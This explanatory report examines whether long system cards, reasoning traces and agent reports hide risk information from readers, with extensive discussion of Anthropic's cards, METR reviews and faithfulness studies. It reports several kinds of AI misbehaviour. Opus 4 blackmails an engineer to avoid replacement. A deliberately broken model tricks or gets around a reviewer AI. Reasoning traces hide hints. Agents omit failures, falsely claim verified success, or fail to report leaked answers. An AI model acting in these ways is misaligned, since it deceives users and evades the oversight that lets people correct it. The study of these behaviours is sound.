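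The ratio isn't a good measure of the evidence. If Anthropic had published a card half as long but kept those seven pages unchanged, the ratio would have doubled and readers would have learned nothing more about hacking. The pages were also consecutive and had their own chapter, so interested readers could have gone straight to them. File size is no better a measure, as Ottenheimer's remark about the file illustrates. The card was a 23-megabyte download, and compressing it to 3 megabytes lost nothing.

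Ottenheimer makes a stronger case about what was missing. Anthropic cited thousands of serious vulnerabilities in its launch announcement, but the hacking chapter contained no count, list or severity breakdown of them. Anthropic may have been unable to publish some of this until the software makers had fixed the flaws. The number appears nowhere in the 244 pages, so whatever the reason, it was omitted rather than buried.

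Ottenheimer also cites a test on the code that runs JavaScript in the Firefox browser. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 types of crash that an older model had already found, and five attempts to exploit each. Mythos Preview took full control in 72.4% of the 250 runs. Two of the bugs accounted for almost all of the successes, and without them the success rate was 4.4%. Ottenheimer cites page 51 for the 72.4% and page 52 for the 4.4%. He complains that the press seized on the larger figure.

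If so, the card's length had little to do with it, because journalists who found the first figure there only had to turn the page to see the second. Both figures are true, but only the first makes a good headline. Journalists may have taken it from the launch post, where Anthropic gave it as 181 working exploits, and never opened the card.

Ottenheimer also accuses Anthropic of burying two failures on page 53. Mythos Preview did not get through a simulated industrial network, and it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. Both results make the model look less dangerous, so playing them down would exaggerate its risk, which a company selling a powerful product could also have reason to do. Most checks for buried information would miss this because they would look only for results that make a model seem less safe.

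### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 drew a different kind of criticism, from people who had read a fuller version than the public could. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was checking how much AI had sped up the company's own research. AI could improve its successors faster than people can make them safe. In the June card, Anthropic had used a sustained doubling in the pace of progress as one of two signs that a model had reached this level of risk, and concluded that its model had not reached it.

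*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses the wording of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

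The two phrases describe the same number but leave quite different impressions. "Not yet by a factor of 2" could mean a factor of 1.3. Readers who knew that 2 was an important threshold would have wanted to hear that Anthropic might already have reached it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The disagreement was mainly about how to describe a borderline estimate. Anthropic could reply that "not yet" was correct because its best guess was below 2 and probably too high, but it had told METR about its doubts without telling the public.

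The August report is 186 pages long, but its length made no difference here. Readers would have been misled just as much if Anthropic had published only the one sentence about research speed. They were misled because Anthropic left out information and rounded a number generously.

Readers still can't settle the dispute themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the review, omits most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose such removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table at least shows readers where the gaps are, whereas they can't tell when a company has left a sentence out of the public version of a report.

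### What readers found anyway

What happened to the Opus 4 card in May 2025 is the best evidence against the idea that long system cards bury risk information. In one test, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company, with access to emails suggesting that a newer model would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Even when the emails indicated that the new model shared its values, Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

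The abstract of that 120-page card listed the kinds of tests Anthropic had run but did not mention blackmail. TechCrunch still reported the blackmail result on the day of release, and the BBC reported it the day after. It is now the only thing many people remember about the model. There is no sign that Anthropic wanted to keep the result quiet.

Blackmail is unusually easy to understand, however, and a journalist would see at once that it is news. The rise from 0.5% to 6.5% in successful attacks on a browser agent takes several sentences to explain. The Opus 4 case suggests that length won't hide a vivid finding, but it is much weaker evidence about technical findings, which are most of the adverse findings in a system card.

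The August risk report is a better test, because its contents were drier. On the evening Anthropic published it, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. The next day, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading for security specialists, picked out an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap at the time, and had now raised its estimate of the past risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The post also noted that Anthropic had moved its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and sounded less confident about automated research.

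Those are the facts a critic would expect a company to bury, and a volunteer published them within a day. But the results of such quick readings depend on the reader. SiliconANGLE described two categories of risk in the report, while ai.rud.is counted four threat models, so people who relied on one account would have come away with a different list of risks from those who relied on the other.

Zvi Mowshowitz, the LessWrong reviewer who admitted to skipping parts of the 319-page card, reviews each new card and has read more of them than almost anyone else. Campsie and colleagues describe his reviews as often book-length, and take the need for them as a sign of how hard the cards have become to follow.

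Skipping was reasonable because each card closely follows the one before, but regular readers skip the familiar passages, where a changed score is easiest to miss. These readers also have limited time. The Mythos Preview card, the June card and the August risk report total 749 pages. Anthropic also published cards for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 during those months, and other companies were releasing models too.

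Yet Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called almost all of the August report meaningfully new. He said that some of it was alarming and that Anthropic had not been obliged to disclose it. His opinion of the company improved moderately, on the assumption that it wasn't silently leaving out the worst. If he is right, cutting the report to half its length would have removed information that an attentive outside reader wanted.

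METR has also read such reports on other people's behalf, with better access than any volunteer. Anthropic gave Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto it or remove passages, but did neither. Even so, most people would trust a review more if the company had no power to stop it.

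These cases show that specialists often find buried results, but not how many they miss. We know about the blackmail, the classifier gap and the browser attacks because somebody found them and wrote about them, and a finding that nobody has noticed can't appear in a list of examples. To estimate how many findings go unnoticed, someone would have to list every adverse finding in a card and check which ones anybody had ever mentioned.

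### Short cards and missing ones

Readers can at least find risk information buried in a long system card, but some models are released without a card. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying the model was not at the frontier. According to Campsie and colleagues, Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model to come with an extensive card. Users of earlier Grok models therefore could not have found out that a safety score had fallen.

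Comparisons between companies also partly favour Anthropic, which has the longest cards. Simula concluded that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with competitors', and about contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. Simula criticised all three equally on other points, such as benchmark results that outsiders can't reproduce.

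Longer cards do not necessarily disclose more, though. Simula also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data while its cards were growing, a change that a reader who compared only page counts would have missed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes one of his reasons. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, Amodei acknowledged, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

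Ball, who writes about technical documentation, took this as an admission that page count and completeness are different things. This is a more serious concession than one about length would have been, because even an outsider patient enough to read all 319 pages cannot recover a result that the company decided not to publish. The dispute over the factor of 2 came to light only because METR had seen the private version.

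Ball also points to a problem that embedded evaluators alone would not solve. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published research on a model it had trained to cheat. When a second AI blocked its commands during coding sessions, the model tried to trick or get around that reviewer in 38% of sessions under one prompt and 86% under another. The security page for Claude Code, the company's coding tool, warned users about attacks by outsiders but not about the model itself trying to get past a reviewer in this way.

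Ball accepts that the research model was broken on purpose. Before that training, the model tried the same thing in only 0% and 2% of sessions, so the omission may not have mattered to ordinary users. But the example shows that a company can publish a finding in full and still not reach the people it concerns, because they read a different document.

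## Do long explanations and reasoning traces mislead their readers?

People tend to trust an AI model's answer more when it comes with a longer explanation, even if the extra text doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. There is less evidence of a separate problem, that the volume of a model's writing keeps readers from finding particular facts. The most direct experiment on this used a simple formula for apartment prices, not a language model.

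### Length and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Each person saw 40 questions, on either academic subjects or trivia, with the model's answer and explanation. The three models in the study correctly answered between 50% and 63% of the questions in the pool.

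The researchers varied the explanations shown to 179 of the participants. Each explanation began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The shortest version contained only that statement, in about nine words. A short version added a brief reason, for a total of 24 to 34 words depending on the model, and a long version had 64 to 115 words.

People were more confident in answers with a short reason than in those with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. The data were 25 times as likely if long explanations raise confidence more than short ones as if length makes no difference. But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants rated the right one higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the nine-word statements, compared with 50% for guessing.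 The analysis favoured no real difference between the two formats.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read superficially and took length as a sign of quality. Players in Jin and colleagues' laboratory game were warier of length, at least in principle, but they had also taken turns as the sender. Chatbot users have no obvious reason to think that a chatbot writes more when it is wrong.

The opening statement also strongly affected participants' confidence, which was much lower after "I am not sure" than after "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the cases where this statement matched the model's internal confidence, participants' ratings followed the model's accuracy more closely, and the statement was more useful to them than the explanation after it.

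A longer explanation could still help people catch mistakes by giving them more to check. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 explanations by GPT-5, after planting a wrong conclusion in seven of them. Participants caught an estimated 54% of the wrong conclusions in medium-length explanations, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. But the margins of error are wide, and each estimate depends on only two or three wrong explanations on average, so some of the difference may come from the questions rather than the length. The study also tested no explanation longer than 150 words.

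### Showing people the whole trace

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested much longer text. They asked high school graduates to judge the reasoning model DeepSeek R1's answers to eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and participants earned a bonus for every answer they judged correctly.

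| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people to accept answers, right or wrong. Their figures don't support this for the full trace. People who saw it accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, and they did slightly better overall than people who saw the shorter summary. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so differences of less than about 13 points could easily be due to chance. The apparent advantage of seeing both sides, which the researchers emphasise, is one of these differences.

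When participants said a trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted that answer 87% of the time, and 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong. They seem to have treated a trace that made sense to them as proof that the answer was correct.

### Too much information on the screen

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing obfuscation by volume. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the formula's predicted price. Only some also saw how the formula worked, including how much it added for each bathroom or square foot.

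Two of the apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the formula priced them far too high. Anyone could have noticed this from the facts on the screen, but people who saw the formula's workings were less likely to correct its mistake than people who didn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices.

The researchers suspected information overload, so in a later experiment some screens included a one-sentence note that the apartment was unusual. The difference between the two groups then essentially disappeared. In the earlier notation, showing the workings lowered *p*, the chance of noticing the odd layout, and the note restored it. Across four experiments with 3,800 participants, the researchers also found no sign that people followed the formula more sensibly when they could see its workings.

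Someone checking a formula for errors would want details of how it works. The participants in this experiment only had to price an apartment, though, and the details distracted them from the one fact that mattered. A reasoning trace could similarly distract a user who only needs to know whether an answer is safe to act on, although nobody in the experiment read anything like one.

### Many claims, less accurate

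Political conversations provide a much larger test of how volume affects readers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, most of whom discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed the models to change people's minds. Models told to argue with facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. They also moved opinions more than models told to use stories or appeal to people's moral values.

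When instructed to use evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims in a typical conversation, up from fewer than ten, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. At those rates, a user would have heard nine or ten false claims instead of about two.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, the number of false claims had no clear link with persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. But the researchers varied the models' instructions and training, not the number of claims directly, so other features of a fact-heavy conversation may have contributed to the persuasion.

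These models made false statements, which is a different fault from burying true ones. Volume also does little to hide errors this common from anyone who checks. If ten of 25 claims are false, someone who checks five at random will find at least one false claim about 94% of the time. Volume helps hide the errors mainly because few people are likely to check anything during a nine-minute chat.

### How training rewards length

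Companies may have accidentally trained their models to write at length. In a common training method, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developer trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict their choices, and then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to pick longer answers, the reward model will learn to score longer answers higher.

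Training can turn a slight preference into a fixed habit. Reward models usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

where *r*A and *r*B are the two answers' rewards. Suppose people pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. Its reward must then be higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the outcome of ideal training. The chance of each answer is proportional to its original chance multiplied by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's reward and β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.41 for the longer answer multiplies its odds by about 58. A model that wrote the longer answer half the time before training would then write it 98% of the time. Real training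 stops short of this ideal but shifts the odds in the same direction.

*A Long Way to Go* (2023), by Singhal and colleagues, was an early study of the link between length and reward in this kind of training. Developers now also use AI models as judges in place of people. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), by Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, compared 12 such judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. People chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time, and the AI judges chose it 64.9% of the time. Ten of the 12 judges chose it more often than people did.

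For overall quality, the gap between judges and people appeared only when the answers differed greatly in length. When the two answers were within 25% of each other in length, judges and people chose the longer one about equally often. When one was at least twice as long, judges chose it 9.1 points more often than people did. Mikhailov and colleagues point out that longer answers also differ in content, so length may not be the cause. People's own preference for longer answers could be sensible if those answers were more complete.

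*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes a related weakness in AI models that judge answers about images. These judges tend to favour the more informative answer even when it is wrong. They were right more than 65% of the time on a test where the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of cases. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the judges did only slightly better than guessing.

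Some newer reward models are biased against long answers instead. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models compare right and wrong answers to school maths problems. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, and the right ones came in an ordinary version of 171 words and a padded version of 477. An older reward model did no better than chance with the ordinary version, but usually picked the right answer when it was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, were more likely to reject a right answer when it was padded. We therefore can't assume that every new model was rewarded for long answers in training, especially since companies rarely publish the reward models they use.

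A simple penalty for length can also make answers worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward that fell as its answers grew longer. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, which would make its answers more likely to mislead readers. Neither problem occurred when they trained it without the penalty.

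### Traces that leave out the real reason

A reasoning trace can run to thousands of words without mentioning what decided the answer. Researchers usually measure faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

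The best-known study of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the study found Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives a lower figure for the same study, under 20%. Young also reports that the unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, even though they left something out.

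Young tested 12 openly available models with the same six types of hint and recorded 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% by model. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. The measured rate depends partly on the method, since Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement than the earlier study.

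Young found no consistent link between length and faithfulness across models. Traces from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B were among the shortest, with a median of 951 tokens (pieces of words), and among the most faithful, at 84.9%. Traces from Seed-1.6-Flash were about the same length but scored 39.7%. Chen and colleagues compared faithful traces with unfaithful ones, whereas Young compared one model with another, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

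The extra length in Chen and colleagues' unfaithful traces may only reflect harder questions. A model probably writes more about a question it finds hard, and it may also be more likely to change its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. If it lands on the hinted option by chance, there is no influence to disclose, but a trace like this will count as unfaithful under a rule like Young's. Difficulty does affect tests of this kind. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), a study of eleven models, excluded questions that the models couldn't solve without help, which roughly halved how often they followed complex hints (those that take some working out to use).

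A better test would be to give a model the same question with the same hint many times, and compare the traces that mention the hint with those that don't. If the traces that don't mention it were still longer, the question's difficulty could not explain the difference. The model might instead be writing an elaborate justification for an answer it took from the hint.

Even then, the fault would be omission, not obfuscation by volume. Cutting text from a trace that never mentions the hint won't reveal the hint. A long justification might make readers less likely to suspect that something is missing, but none of these studies tested that on people.

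*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) offers the milder view that a trace which doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When researchers sampled 16 traces for each question, one small model's score for mentioning the hint, a professor's opinion, in at least one trace was close to 90%. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its traces would score 89% with 16 attempts, and a user normally sees only one trace. Extra attempts also didn't raise the score much for other kinds of hint.

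The problem also occurs without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models sometimes give the same answer to two questions that logically need opposite answers, with different reasoning each time. The results for complex hints are more reassuring. The eleven models concealed simple hints to very different degrees, but with one clear exception they seldom concealed their use of complex ones, because a hint is hard to leave out when the model has to work through it in writing.

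Volume probably matters more when the trace mentions the hint and the answer doesn't. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The method is rough, because a trace can repeat the word "professor" without admitting any influence. But a user who reads only the answer will usually miss the hint, much as people who read only the summary of Anthropic's June card missed the browser attacks. To find it, they would have to read the trace, if the company shows it at all. For three of the models, the median trace length was between about 2,900 and 3,800 tokens.

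### Errors that nobody can find

Even readers with unlimited time can miss the flaw in an argument. Researchers discovered this while testing debate, a proposed way to supervise AI models that know more than their human supervisors. Two models argue for different answers, and a person judges which is right. The hope is that a model can expose its opponent's lie more easily than the judge could.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported from trials with human debaters and judges that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

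For example, suppose debater A claims that 8,051 is prime, meaning that only 1 and 8,051 divide it exactly. If it weren't prime, it would have a factor between 2 and 89, so A splits the claim into ten parts: no factor from 2 to 9, none from 10 to 18, and so on up to 89. Debater B has to challenge one part. The first nine parts are true, but the last is false because 8,051 is 83 × 97. B can find the mistake in seconds by trying every number.

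Now suppose the number has 600 digits. Quick tests can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors, which may be far too hard to find. B then knows that one of the ten parts is false but has only a one in ten chance of guessing which. If A splits each part into ten again, for five rounds in all, B's chance falls to one in 100,000. The judge will almost certainly see B challenge a true statement and lose. This works even though A doesn't know where the error is either.

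This differs from obfuscation by volume because every part of the argument is necessary, and a shorter version would not make the false part easier to spot. Extra readers can make a big difference with a system card, but they would hardly help here.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses the problem by having B estimate how likely each part is to be true, rather than find the false part. For the 600-digit number, B can give each of the ten parts a 90% chance, which is consistent with knowing that one of them is wrong. To win, A would have to show that one of these estimates is off, which A can't do without finding the factor. The paper proves that an honest debater can win under this system with about as much computation as a dishonest one.

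The proof assumes that an honest debater has a stable argument, one whose conclusion barely changes if the estimates for its parts are slightly wrong. Many long arguments are not stable. Suppose the 600-digit number really is prime, and an honest A splits the claim into a million true parts. If B gives each part a 99.9999% chance of being true, every estimate is almost exactly right. But if we treat the parts as independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%, and a judge would wrongly reject the claim. The honest debater needs an argument with fewer parts, or one whose conclusion remains likely despite a little doubt about each part. For some true claims, no one may know of such an argument.

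## Do AI agents bury failures in long reports of their own work?

In Anthropic's own tests, its recent models rarely leave a failure out of a report altogether. The tests don't measure whether a person reading the report would notice the failures it mentions.

People increasingly rely on these reports because they no longer watch the work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, describes jobs that run for hours or days, sometimes overnight. The agent's final message may be the first thing the user reads about the work. Users can't easily check that message against the model's reasoning, because Anthropic gives them only a summary of the reasoning.

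### Four faults in a closing report

Suppose a shop asks an agent to copy 12,000 customer records into a new database. The agent copies 11,660 and skips 340 that have no email address. Its report could mislead the shop's owner in four ways.

| Fault | Invented report |
|---|---|
| False claim of success | "All 12,000 customer records are now in the new database." |
| Omitted failure | "The new database is running. I copied customer records across and backed up the old system." |
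| Failure mentioned late | Six paragraphs about the backup, the new tables and the faster search, then "I skipped 340 records that had no email address." |
| Unreadable shorthand | "Migration OK → 340 null-key rows → deferred to pass 2." |

Only the late mention is obfuscation by volume. If we deleted the six paragraphs before it, the owner would see at once that some records were missing. Cutting text would not correct the false claim or restore the omitted failure, and the shorthand report is already very short.

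### The summary-honesty test

Anthropic's June 2026 system card reports a test of whether models omit failures when summarizing their work (pp. 153–154). Anthropic gave each model the record of a coding session that had gone wrong, presented it as the model's own work, and asked for a summary. In some sessions tests were failing, and in others the agent had not built a feature the user wanted or had made a design decision without approval.

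The imaginary user asked the model for either a status report or a pull request description, the note a programmer attaches to a proposed code change. Sometimes the request was neutral, and sometimes the user first congratulated the model on doing a great job. Anthropic counted a summary as dishonest if the model did not tell the user about the failures unprompted.

Anthropic shows the rates only in a chart. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide to the card for software teams, lists them as 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 51.9% for Opus 4.6, 6.0% for Mythos 5, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. The last three rates are too close to rank the models with much confidence. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, so the gap between their rates is probably due to chance or to Fable's safeguards, which pass some requests to Opus 4.8.

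The drop from more than 50% to about 5% is much too large to be chance, but the choice of sessions may exaggerate it. Anthropic picked sessions from earlier training runs in which the model being trained had misled the user. It doesn't name that model, but if it was a close relative of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, those two would do badly partly because Anthropic had selected their typical mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges this problem for another test in the same card, which it built from cases where Opus 4.6 had invented a tool's output.

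The rates also don't measure how often agents mislead people in ordinary work. Anthropic chose sessions likely to lead a model to gloss over failures, which probably makes the rates too high. But the sessions were shorter than real ones with similar failures, and Anthropic expects models to gloss over failures most often in long sessions, so the rates could instead be too low. Anthropic still thinks that models that do better on the test will also do better in real use.

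The bigger limitation is the evaluation's definition of dishonesty. A model that mentions a failing test in the last line of a long summary has still disclosed it, so it would presumably pass. The evaluation can therefore detect the second report in the table above, but not the third.

Users may miss many of an agent's failures even when it reports nearly all of them. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent fails at part of the task in 30 of every 100 jobs, and users notice half of the failures it reports. If the agent omits 65.2% of its failures, it leaves out about 20 and users overlook about five of the other ten, so they miss about 25 in total. If it omits only 4.6%, it leaves out about one, but users still miss about 16 in total because they overlook half of the rest. Omissions fall by more than 90%, but missed failures fall by only a little over a third.

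The assumption that users notice half is a guess. If they noticed 90%, they would miss only about four failures with the more honest agent, but they would still overlook more failures than the agent omitted.

### Failures that sound like choices

Another test in the June card shows how a model can mention a problem and still play it down. Anthropic asked models to analyse a dataset using existing code, with a flaw in either the data or the code. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 both identified the flaw every time, but Mythos 5 was more likely to describe it as a deliberate feature of the code.

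In one example, two of 42 people had no recorded age, and the code treated them as zero years old. Opus 4.8 corrected this and explained how to reverse the change. Mythos 5 kept the zeros, which lowered the average age from 37 to 35.24. In its report, it called them a "convention" and noted that they made both the average and the median too low. Everything in the report was true, but a user who skimmed it might assume that someone had chosen to count missing ages as zero.

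Models are also less likely to disclose things that reflect badly on them. Anthropic gave them problems on its internal systems, deliberately made it easy for the answers to leak, and checked whether models that had seen a leaked answer reported this in their final summary. Of the Claude models it tested, only Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 reported the leaks without being told to. Even when told to, Mythos 5 failed to report them in about a quarter of cases. When Anthropic told the models that using leaked information was cheating, all of them became less likely to mention the leaks.

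But when Anthropic asked the models afterwards whether they had seen leaked information, they admitted it in the vast majority of cases. This suggests that a user can learn a lot by asking one direct question after a job, provided the user knows what to ask. The shop's owner is unlikely to ask about missing email addresses, but asking "Did you skip anything?" might be enough.

### False claims of success

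Anthropic's staff have received false reports. The June card describes five failures by a near-final version of Mythos 5, which Digital Applied said came from 886 internal uses. In one, the model rebuilt a workflow for revenue data, ran several checks on the code and reported that it had verified the work "end-to-end". It had never run the workflow, which failed as soon as the user tried it. In another, the model monitored a new software release and reported no increase in errors. It had searched for only one kind of error, while 77,000 of another kind occurred.

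These reports would have been just as misleading if they had been a tenth as long. In the workflow case, the accurate list of checks may have made the false claim more believable, but nobody tested that.

In its September 2026 card, Anthropic measures how often its models made false reports in training. An automated classifier looked for episodes in which a model's final account of its work contradicted what it had done. In training environments that all the models shared, the classifier found this in 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

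We can't compare the 0.18% from training with Fable 5's 4.6% in the summary test. The training figure covers all kinds of episodes, including those where the model succeeded and had no failure to report, and Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut contradictions. It would probably not flag a report that left out a failure without denying it, and there is no reason to think it would flag one that mentioned a failure late in a long text.

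Anthropic also found that, in its automated behaviour tests, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had finished a task. Anthropic warns that these tests include relatively few very long tasks, where users depend most on the closing report.

Readers of the newer cards can't easily tell whether summaries have become more or less honest since June. The summary-honesty test is missing from the contents lists of both the September card and Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5, although the July card still lists three tests that appeared beside it in June. Anthropic may have dropped the test because recent models had little room to improve on it. All these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, so they are weak evidence about agents from other companies.

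### Advice to developers

A company's guides to its models are useful evidence of what goes wrong, because it has little reason to tell customers how to fix a fault that a model doesn't have. In its guide for Fable 5, Anthropic warns that after a long job the model may write in dense shorthand, go into deep technical detail or refer to reasoning the user never saw. It can also write too much, for instance by explaining causes at length or surveying options it won't pursue.

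To prevent false progress reports, Anthropic recommends instructing the model to check each claim against a tool result, such as test output, before reporting it. The model should also say when it has skipped a step or has not verified something. Anthropic says this nearly eliminated made-up status reports, even in tasks designed to produce them, but gives no figures.

Checking claims this way would prevent the shop's agent from writing that all 12,000 records had been copied. It would not remove the six paragraphs before the bad news, because each statement in them could be true and well supported. It could even make the report longer, since the instruction requires the model to include the output when tests fail.

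In separate guidance on length, Anthropic recommends telling the model to begin with the outcome and leave out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next. That test is close to the definition of material information used earlier. Anthropic also advises against saving space with fragments, abbreviations and arrows, and adds, "If you have to choose between short and clear, choose clear."

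The shop's agent could follow this advice by writing: "I copied 11,660 of the 12,000 customer records. The other 340 have no email address, which the new database requires. Should I add a placeholder or leave them out?" This is longer than the shorthand report, but the owner can understand it and act on it.

A model that has to select what would change the reader's decision could misjudge this and omit a failure entirely instead of burying it. For example, it might leave out 340 old records because it wrongly decides that nobody will care about them. An instruction to list everything that failed or was skipped, however minor it seems, would reduce this risk but make the report somewhat longer.

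Later models seem to have improved. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), testers found that these models communicate more clearly than earlier Fable and Mythos models. But Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still has a section on making final reports easy to follow. It also warns that the model sometimes stops before the work is done and ends with a list of what remains. The list is honest, but a user who reads only the first paragraph may think the job is finished.

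Developers who want shorter replies from a model have to ask for them in the prompt. Anthropic found that the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks, barely changes the length of its replies.

### The reader's workload

Some of the extra text in a report may come from Mythos 5's habit of stressing its compliance when it suspects that something is grading it. Digital Applied reports that when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of this suspicion, the model made fewer such remarks, but its solutions stayed essentially the same. A user could therefore skip these remarks without missing anything about the work. The problem is probably smaller in real use, where these signals appeared in about 3% of coding sessions, compared with about 24% of training episodes in the environments where models were most likely to play to the grader.

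An agent can also bury a mistake in the work itself. Anthropic warns that at higher effort settings, Fable 5 may tidy or restructure code that nobody asked it to change. Suppose it fixes a bug with 40 new lines, one of which is wrong, and also tidies 360 other lines. A reviewer with time to read 100 lines could have read the whole fix if it had come alone. But if they read 100 of the 400 lines at random, they have a 25% chance of reading the faulty line, and they still have to recognise the mistake.

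The number of reports matters as well as their length. Suppose a programmer supervises five agents, each of which finishes a job every hour and writes a report on it. In an eight-hour day they produce 40 reports. If the programmer can spend 90 minutes on these, each report gets a little over two minutes, enough to read about 560 words. The programmer would notice a failure described in the first paragraph of a 1,500-word report, but would probably miss one in the last paragraph.

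Agents also write reports for one another. Fable 5 hands parts of a job to other agents more readily than earlier models did, and the main agent must decide which of the problems they report to pass on to the user. If agents pass on 90% of failures at each stage, the user will hear about 81% of those that arise two stages away. The main agent can read a long report in full, so volume may matter less between agents than between an agent and a person.

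Anthropic suggests having a separate agent check the work, because an agent that starts fresh tends to find more problems than a model reviewing its own work. It also suggests giving the model a tool that sends the user a message word for word during a job. The shop's agent could use this tool to ask about the 340 records as soon as it found them, so the user wouldn't have to find the question among six paragraphs about the database. However, Fable 5 rarely uses the tool without an instruction, so developers have to tell it when to do so.

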